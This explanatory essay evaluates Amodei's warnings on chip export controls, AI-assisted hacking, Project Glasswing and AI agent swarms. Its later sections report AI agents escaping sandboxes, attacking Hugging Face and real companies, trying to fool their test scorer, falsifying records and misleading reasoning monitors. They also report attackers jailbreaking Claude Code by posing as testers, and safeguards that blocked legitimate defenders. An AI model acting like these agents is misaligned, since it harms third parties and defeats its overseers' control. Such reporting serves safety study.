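Amodei says democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out mass surveillance of citizens and mass propaganda. He accepts autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, but with great caution. In June he proposed that a court or legal panel be able to switch them off. He also wanted to ban the use of autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop the government from buying citizens' data in bulk. His rule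 is hard to apply to weapons, since a drone army built to defend Taiwan could also patrol an American city.

### Chip export controls

Amodei's main remedy against autocracies is to stop selling China advanced chips, chip-making machines and datacentres. He calls this perhaps the most important single action available. Powerful AI requires enormous numbers of chips, and he believes China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing the best ones. He expects powerful AI to arrive during those years, so democracies that withheld the chips would build it first and could use part of their lead to build it more carefully. He doubts that the lead would last more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips.

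He has argued for this since at least January 2025, when he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in The Wall Street Journal. By then the United States had been restricting exports of AI chips for more than two years, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, dates the first controls on chip-making equipment to 2019. Later in 2025 Trump dropped a ban on selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had persuaded Trump that it was better for China to depend on American-designed chips than to go without them.

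Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the casings. The Irish Times (2026) reported the comparison along with his clashes with David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, over regulation. In testimony to a House committee that month, FDD (2026), a think tank critical of Beijing, similarly likened the sales to giving China the technology that keeps American nuclear submarines quiet.

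The North Korean comparison is loose, because a nuclear warhead has no civilian use and most AI chips do ordinary commercial work. Amodei answers Huang better when he argues directly that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever it can buy abroad, so American sales would help it in the meantime without making it dependent. But if China is that determined, export controls can only delay it, and they protect Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition while those companies catch up.

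Some evidence suggests that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on chips were. He also said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. A vice-president at Tencent's cloud business called the chip shortage the most severe problem in 2025. Both men would benefit if the controls ended, so they have a reason to stress the damage. Amodei has an interest too, because the controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

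### The race with China

In June Amodei wrote that AI would reshape world politics "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". He thought a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He also wrote that the most powerful AI might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes, and would then need stricter rules than he was proposing.

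If AI is like nuclear weapons, governments might try to control it in the same way. That depends on each side being able to check what the other is doing. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963, the difference between the American and Soviet positions on banning all nuclear tests could be summed up by the number of inspections each would allow per year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. That summer they settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, the kind they found hardest to detect from a distance.

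AI may be even harder to inspect, because a datacentre training a forbidden model can look much like one doing permitted work. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the history of arms control an inadequate model and quotes Anthropic's own doubts. The company cited the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles and observed that such inspection systems took decades to build, adding, "We don't have that long."

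Some critics call Amodei's position nationalism and think he is helping to create the race he fears. They argue that a government can repress its own people without threatening other countries, so he should ask whether China is aggressive rather than autocratic. They also cite the "security dilemma", in which each side's defensive measures look like preparations for attack and push the other to arm itself. They add that an AI arms race would be very profitable for Anthropic.

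The distinction between autocratic and aggressive governments is fair, and Amodei tends to blur it. He could answer that a government's intentions may change once it has an overwhelming advantage. But the same is true of the United States, and officials in Beijing could use that argument to justify racing. A coalition that builds AI-powered drones while denying China chips, as Amodei proposed in June, would look threatening to them whatever its members intended.

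AI Impacts, a research group, asks why the heads of the AI companies treat the race as unstoppable. It suggests that if Amodei and his rivals agreed that they wanted to pause, they could probably win over the other people they needed, and it asks what prevents them from approaching China's leader. NIPP, a US policy institute, argues that Beijing favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat, as it says the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. The risk of cheating is a good reason to insist on inspections but a weaker reason to refuse any agreement, since the US and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under their 1987 treaty despite deep distrust.

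Others want to compete and negotiate at the same time. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told a House committee that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived". He wanted the United States to outcompete China while staying open to a narrow dialogue, and perhaps a treaty if each side could verify the other's compliance.

Amodei has moved towards this position. In January he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop, but in September he proposed that democracies try to coordinate with them, as far as possible, on slowing AI down. His wish to preserve the American lead makes such coordination harder. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. Under that approach, chip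 controls might be most valuable as something the United States could offer to lift. Amodei wrote in January that he would refuse to sell China the chips even if powerful AI were much further away.

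## Cyberattacks by people using AI

Criminals and spies already use AI to break into computers, though no terrorist is known to have started an epidemic with its help. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI-led cyberattacks had happened "in the wild", some on a large scale. He expected them to become the main kind of cyberattack and an unprecedented threat to computer systems around the world.

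He still worried less about hacking than about biological attacks. Cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and he saw at least some hope that defenders could keep up if they invested enough. He didn't explain this hope, but it is plausible, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, whereas vaccinating millions of people takes months. It is harder to reconcile with his claim in the same essay that sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world, though both can be true if defenders get the best models before attackers do.

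By June, Amodei thought serious cyber risks had arrived. In September he mentioned hacking by people only briefly and concentrated on attacks that AI agents start on their own. He also wrote that the models of 2023 could not carry out significant cyberattacks, so by his account the danger had grown from almost nothing in three years.

### How AI changes the economics of hacking

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the software's makers did not intend. An attacker has to find one and then write an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of it. The people who maintain the software have to confirm the flaw, write a patch that fixes it, and get users to install the patch.

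AI speeds up finding and exploiting software flaws more than it speeds up fixing them. A model can search code day and night and test an exploit by running it. Patching still depends heavily on people, who must check that the repair doesn't break anything else. A hospital may then have to wait for a quiet weekend to install the patch.

By convention, researchers who discover a flaw keep it secret for up to 90 days so that maintainers can fix it. Publishing the details warns users, but it also shows attackers where to look. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in October 2026. Users who take a month to install a patch are therefore exposed during the most dangerous period.

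AI also makes each attack cheaper. Suppose a break-in takes $10,000 of skilled labour and has a 5 percent chance of earning $100,000. The average return is $5,000, so a sensible criminal wouldn't try it. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same attack makes an average profit of $4,000. Anthropic makes this argument about the attackers it has caught, and expects them to go after targets that weren't worth the effort before.

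### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the first well-known case in mid-September 2025. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke in only "in a small number of cases", according to Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025).

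The attackers chose the targets and persuaded Claude to help by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Fortune (2025) quoted Anthropic's claim that the attackers had used AI "not just as an advisor, but to execute the cyberattacks themselves". Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack.

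Several security specialists doubted this account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that let other defenders recognise an attack. He added that the attackers used standard methods that existing tools could detect. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that the attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else. Yann LeCun accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence.

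Anthropic gave the sceptics some support by reporting that Claude had often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented login details that didn't work. The figure of 80 to 90 percent is the weakest part of the account, because only Anthropic could see the records behind it. The complaint about missing traces is also fair, though their absence doesn't suggest that the campaign never happened. Anthropic partly answered that complaint in September 2026 by publishing such traces for several new cases.

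### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first, and set aside up to $100 million in free usage.

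Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing*, a May 2026 update, that no AI developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. It reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks.

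The alarm soon faded among specialists. A month after the launch, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the industry's reaction was measured. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as powerful.

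*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside assessment by Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence as of June and treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It combines about fifteen tests, most of them about exploiting flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's general model, scored about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview or relied on tests that both models nearly completed.

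Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing had paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier AI tools.

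Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype. It expected that if everyone had access to them, defenders would need to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. This supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, because the model improved most clearly at exploiting flaws, a skill attackers need more than defenders do.

### More flaws, and a steady share exploited

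Organisations record publicly known vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue, where each gets a CVE ("Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures") number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributed most of what the company was seeing to people using AI to search for flaws.

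VulnCheck also found that attackers were still exploiting only about 1.4 percent of vulnerabilities. At a constant share, twice as many vulnerabilities would mean twice as many exploited ones, roughly 1,400 instead of 700. If AI had helped only defenders, the share should have fallen.

The real increase may be smaller. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows 674 flaws newly catalogued as exploited in the first eight months of 2026, or about 1,000 a year. Its makers warn against dividing exploited flaws by recorded ones. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so the number of recorded flaws has grown partly for administrative reasons, which makes the 1.4 percent figure weak evidence for either side.

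Attacks on medical software show how little time defenders can have. In November 2026 VulnCheck and others published more than 100 vulnerabilities in OpenEMR, a free patient-record system used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. VulnCheck set up decoy copies in seven countries. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that the first attacks came within 24 hours, and that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 over the next 23 days. Baines gives no evidence that the attackers used AI, and they didn't need it to find the flaws because defenders had just published them.

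### Flaws reported and flaws fixed

Glasswing gives an unusually detailed picture of how slowly patches follow discoveries. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of what its models have found in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. On 2 November it showed these totals:

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
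| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. More than half of those reports had gone out without an independent check, often because maintainers had asked for everything at once.

The researcher Patrick Garrity gives a much lower count in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 15 more than in September. Cornelißen (2026) compared the two counts in *Glasswing* and found that Garrity had left out patches that maintainers had released but the ledger didn't mark as fixed. Cornelißen also pointed out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its article with an advertisement for its products.

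The backlog grew even by Anthropic's higher count. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the company's dashboard listed 421 patches in early September. By November the number of patches had risen by 208, while the models had found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws.

Garrity also doubts the quality of the findings. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers called only 51.3 percent that serious. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), curl's maintainer examined 34 later reports from Anthropic and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of findings are real covers only the sixth that outside firms have reviewed, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers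 don't intend to fix. Curl is an unusually hard test, but these figures suggest that Anthropic's early totals of serious flaws were too high.

Garrity's other, weaker argument is that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But defenders found these flaws first and reported them privately, so a successful programme would lead to few attacks, whereas criminals with the same model would not report the flaws they found.

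Companies that repair their own software do much better. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning service patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using a model already on sale to the public. Glasswing partners' repairs to their own products don't appear on the dashboard either. Defence therefore seems to keep up best where a company has paid engineers and controls the code. Volunteers are falling behind, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reports. The large companies also depend on the volunteers' code, so the backlog is a problem for them.

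### The cases of September 2026

The cyber cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report are the best evidence of what attackers do with AI. They date from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

The most sophisticated attackers were apparently Russian spies, who targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected one of their hacking tools, AI agents rewrote the tool until the software no longer detected it. Detection normally forces spies to build new tools, and this automation removes much of that work. The group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including plans for drone technology.

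Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another attack, they used one stolen login token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Chinese-speaking hackers, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. One of their automated systems found more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in network equipment in a single month.

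A lone French-speaking activist attacked 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and broke into at least 14. The activist used stolen access keys for the month-long campaign, so the keys' owners paid for the AI. The state-sponsored group of 2025 attacked fewer organisations and succeeded in only a small number of them. The comparison is rough because a political party's website is usually easier to break into than a large technology company. Still, the number of break-ins by one person supports Amodei's view that AI gives ordinary attackers abilities that once required a team.

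Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack, and that people still chose the targets and decided how to profit. In several of the most serious cases, a person directed every step. The company concluded that "the economics of the attacks have changed", but it can't say how many of the break-ins would have happened without AI, and it sees only attackers who used Claude. The cases establish that AI makes hacking faster and cheaper, but they don't show that AI-led attacks have become the main kind, as Amodei predicted they would.

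### How long defenders' advantage can last

Anthropic found no malicious hacking that used Mythos or Claude Fable, the general-release model of the same class. This suggests that the company's safeguards and restrictions were working, though the attackers had done a great deal with weaker models.

Restricting one company's model only delays the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that governments no longer thought they could keep AI's hacking abilities away from malicious users. Models that anyone can download were improving too, and their developers can't withdraw them or monitor their use.

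The UK AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster estimate, though the institute didn't know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

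Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, which would mean leading models in general were due to reach its level around November 2026. That month, maintainers had not patched nearly nine in ten of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Amodei's hope that defence could keep up depends on closing the gap between reported and patched flaws, and finding more flaws will not do that unless maintainers also get more help with repairs.

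## The claim that AI agents could take over the internet within a year

On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that he worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" and holding it with "a persistent botnet", "potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Nobody would order such an attack, whereas criminals and spies who attack computers with AI still choose their victims. He wrote that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful "without the necessary guardrails".

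This is his most specific warning because it includes a method, a cost and a date. He says a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, without predicting that one will.

Amodei based his forecast on an attack in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, and did little damage. He argued that a swarm with greater capabilities "but a similar level of misalignment" could have caused a catastrophe. AI was improving faster, largely because it had begun to help build its successors, so he thought such a swarm might exist within a year. The forecast assumes that agents will keep misbehaving much as they did in July, that they will become far better at hacking, and that companies won't install adequate safeguards in time.

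### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to break in. It proves this by retrieving a hidden string of characters, the "flag". OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer without internet access. It ran the test without many of the safeguards on its public products to find out what the models could do.

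OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some were impossible because the flaw did not offer a way in. Agents stuck on such tasks drove the events that followed.

The agents could install software from a shared internal store, and found they could leave messages for one another there. In the first known message, on 12 May during training, an agent asked the others for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent used the store to reach the internet. By 4 July the agents had overloaded the store and caused an outage. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. One OpenAI team had noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with the outage did not grasp their importance.

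On 8 July the agents set up a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. On 9 July an agent took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and the swarm later used it as a base. On 10 July another agent found working Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online.

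The next day, about 700 agents took part in the break-in. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the attack took hours and would have taken a human hacker weeks.

After Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, they went back to attacking OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster there. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity.

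### Why the agents did it

The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking in. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer, and they thought records on Hugging Face might help them understand it. METR concluded that this was the main motive for the attack, more than stealing answers.

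OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. They could have passed with the flags they already had.

Amodei described the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. METR's evidence supports a milder description. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, but their recruiters often looked for agents with little to lose, such as those that had nearly used up their budget or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. The agents also interfered with one another, and a few refused to take part because the attack was unethical.

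Few agents refused, however. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, although their written reasoning shows they recognised it was outside their task. Amodei also called the targets "unrelated to the task at hand", which is too strong, because the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass the test, even though nobody had asked them to.

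METR's investigation had limits that matter for Amodei's forecast. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long records. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without disclosing it. The investigators did not examine the earlier misbehaviour in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own network. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, which is what Amodei fears.

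OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to its own training. One training run had rewarded agents for searching for hidden files and testing the limits of their tools, and they had done so increasingly during the run. OpenAI thinks agents learned to contact one another from exercises that let them work as a team. The company called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last one people get.

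### Incidents at other companies

Amodei said similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry. The closest parallels come from OpenAI itself. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) describes how agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's took over a nearly abandoned wiki for German programmers. They wrote about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, trading answers and tips for getting around their restrictions. Researchers found at least ten more websites that the agents had used in the same way.

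Researchers also linked OpenAI's agents to hundreds of malicious packages that appeared in May on RubyGems, a public library of software. RubyGems had not confirmed the link by mid-September, according to 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). Duprey (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Warned Rogue AI Bots Could Seize the 'Entire Internet.'* that later in September OpenAI was notifying dozens of organisations about incidents involving its agents. So the July swarm was probably not an isolated event, at least at OpenAI.

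Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases among 141,006 test runs, and the company found a fourth in August. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking out.

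The models behaved quite differently from one another:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most software written in the Python language. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's stolen login details to go further.
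- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real. When researchers reran the episode, the model usually carried on, so they think the good outcome may have been luck.

The PyPI case is the closest to a botnet, because Claude's code spread to machines that Claude had not chosen. PyPI's automatic defences then removed the package. In every case one copy of Claude worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence. Anthropic's incidents support Amodei's claim that misbehaviour is widespread, but they provide little evidence about swarms of agents.

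Meta disclosed a similar break-in on 5 August, the third by an AI company's model in a few weeks, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Meta said its model had exploited a flaw in an outside service, according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). A mistake by Meta's testing partner had given the model internet access, according to Moon's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (2026).

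### Whether a swarm would have a reason to build a botnet

Some researchers dispute that the July agents were out of control. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, as saying that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in sandboxes with extremely lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who works at the security company SentinelOne and advises OpenAI on frontier risks, blamed negligence rather than a super-capable AI.

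Both men have a point about OpenAI, which missed several chances to stop the agents. But if training taught agents to attack a company nobody had told them to attack, the training went wrong and the agents were misaligned. OpenAI's negligence is also no reason to dismiss Amodei's forecast, which requires only that some company be careless again when it has better models.

A bigger problem for the forecast is that the agents were trying to pass a test, and a worldwide botnet would not obviously have helped them do that. An agent with a similar aim might stop once it had its score.

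According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect login details, access and information because these might be useful to the group. A more capable swarm might hijack computers for the same reason, since computing power is useful for nearly any task. That would be a real-life example of the power-seeking described in an argument that Amodei criticised in January as too theoretical. The July agents took only a short step in that direction, and each agent's work ended with its test run. To keep a botnet running for months, a swarm would need a purpose that continued after any test had ended.

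### How much better the agents would have to become

The July attack reached parts of two companies and a program belonging to a customer of a third, which is far less than the whole internet.

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that AI's cyber abilities double every 4.7 months. If that continues, they would grow roughly 2.4-fold in six months and 5.9-fold in a year. The institute's older, slower estimate of eight months implies 1.7-fold and 2.8-fold growth. Amodei thinks progress is accelerating, so he could reasonably assume faster growth.

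The number of computers an agent can take over doesn't rise evenly with its hacking ability, so a sixfold improvement can't be compared directly with the size of the internet. If an agent is just short of being able to break into a widely used piece of software, a slight improvement may take it from controlling none of the computers that run it to controlling all of them. Companies can also run more agents at once. A sudden jump is therefore possible, but this gives no reason to expect one by any particular date.

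*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) gives one example of what is already feasible. Researchers at the security firm Calif used AI to help build a worm, a program that spreads by itself, for the Chinese messaging app WeChat. It could take over an account, read the private messages and spread to the user's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. However, people directed the work, and the worm attacked only one app.

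### What past botnets reached

An attacker can build and run a botnet without AI. The attacker installs a malicious program on thousands of devices, often without the owners noticing, and then controls them all remotely. Together, several hundred thousand hijacked security cameras can send so much traffic to a website that nobody else can use it.

In 2016, the Mirai botnet infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak in November, according to 字母榜. In March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada acted together against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices in total, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. Their operators had rented the devices out to other criminals and launched hundreds of thousands of attacks.

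If the internet connects around 20 billion devices, the four botnets together held about 0.015 percent of them, and taking over every device would require a botnet more than 6,000 times as large. Mirai spread mainly by trying a short list of factory-set passwords, so it could infect only devices whose owners had never changed the password. The best reason to think that an AI botnet could grow larger than any before it is that a swarm could search for a new weakness whenever it ran out of devices to infect.

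Amodei's estimate of the damage also suggests that he means more than cameras. Damage of $200 billion across 3 million devices would be about $67,000 per device, far more than a camera or router is worth. To do that much harm, a swarm would have to reach systems that many people depend on, such as banks, cloud providers and power grids.

### What "the entire internet" could mean

A literal takeover of the internet would be close to impossible because the internet consists of many separate networks that run on different technology, and no single flaw gives access to all of them. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that a complete takeover would be nearly impossible and very expensive even for AI agents, and that the more useful question was "what 'take over' means operationally", which Amodei does not explain.

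The claim is more plausible if read loosely, to mean that a swarm of AI agents might control so many important systems that people could no longer rely on the internet, even if most devices were untouched. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. Engineers began repairs at once, but an attacker who gained access to a similar supplier could cause such damage deliberately and resist the repairs.

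Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, since they would need to break into only a few widely used software providers. Of the specialists she quotes, his view is closest to Amodei's, though "many billions" is still far less than hundreds of billions. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the concept would become reality. That is a fair criticism of the essay, which states the forecast in one sentence and gives no intermediate steps.

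### Where the agents would run

An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run because the victims pay for the electricity, but AI agents need powerful computers. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, pointed out that an AI company can monitor agents that use its models and cut them off, while attackers who use freely available models still have to pay for computing power. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

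John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that he would worry more if models could copy themselves to other systems. Then people might shut a model down in one country only to see it reappear in another. He considers this unrealistic for now, because the best models need huge datacentres and few places could host them.

Thickstun's argument is strong against the idea that a frontier model could run on everyone's laptop. It is weaker against a botnet, since the hijacked devices would not have to run the model. Agents in one datacentre could control simple programs on millions of devices, as human hackers do now. But such a swarm could not survive the loss of its datacentre, and Amodei's botnet is supposed to be persistent.

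The July attack illustrates how much the agents depended on their hosts. Many test runs, including those of all the attack's main coordinators, ended around the start of 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply.

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He told Ortutay that agents might escape this dependence by renting computers from a cloud provider with stolen money or cryptocurrency and running where their original developer could not switch them off. Parts of this have already happened on a small scale. OpenAI's agents used a hijacked program on Modal's computers as a base, and Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number but failed to get any. Claude did not copy itself to another system in any of the first three incidents that Anthropic disclosed.

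### Whether the missing guardrails weaken the case

In its own experiments, OpenAI found that adding the missing safeguards, the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses, could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests more than 100-fold. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

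This is good evidence that the public's ordinary use of ChatGPT is much safer than the July tests were. It is less reassuring about what happens inside AI companies, which need to test models without safeguards to find out how dangerous the models are. The companies run these tests on their newest models, before anyone understands them well.

A hundredfold reduction may also be too little when there are very many agents. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 5 percent of agents would attack infrastructure without safeguards and 0.05 percent would with them. Among 20,000 agents, the number of attackers would fall from 1,000 to 10. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and one of them founded the message board that about 1,200 came to use. Ten attackers could matter if others followed them, though safeguards would presumably make the others less willing to follow.

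Some safeguards can also fail for the same reason that the agents misbehave. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught its own incidents. Those that block actions as they happen worked reliably, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them too. About 7 percent of the OpenAI agents whose records METR examined had falsified small parts of those records, apparently to test a way of deceiving the scorer.

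OpenAI and Anthropic have both added safeguards since the summer. OpenAI now requires monitoring for tests of its more capable models, and its staff are expected to pause an activity within 30 minutes of a severe alert unless they can show that the alert is false. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic has installed a program that stops a test and alerts a person when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. These measures make a repeat of July's events less likely there, but they don't cover models that anyone can download, which OpenAI expects to reach comparable hacking ability soon.

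### Defenders who use AI

Hugging Face first tried to fight the attack with models from leading American companies, but their safeguards treated the attackers' code as dangerous and blocked them from examining it. The company then turned to a freely available Chinese model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that it was dangerous to depend on the American models during an attack (*Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, 2026). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) likewise judged the Chinese model far more useful for security in this case.

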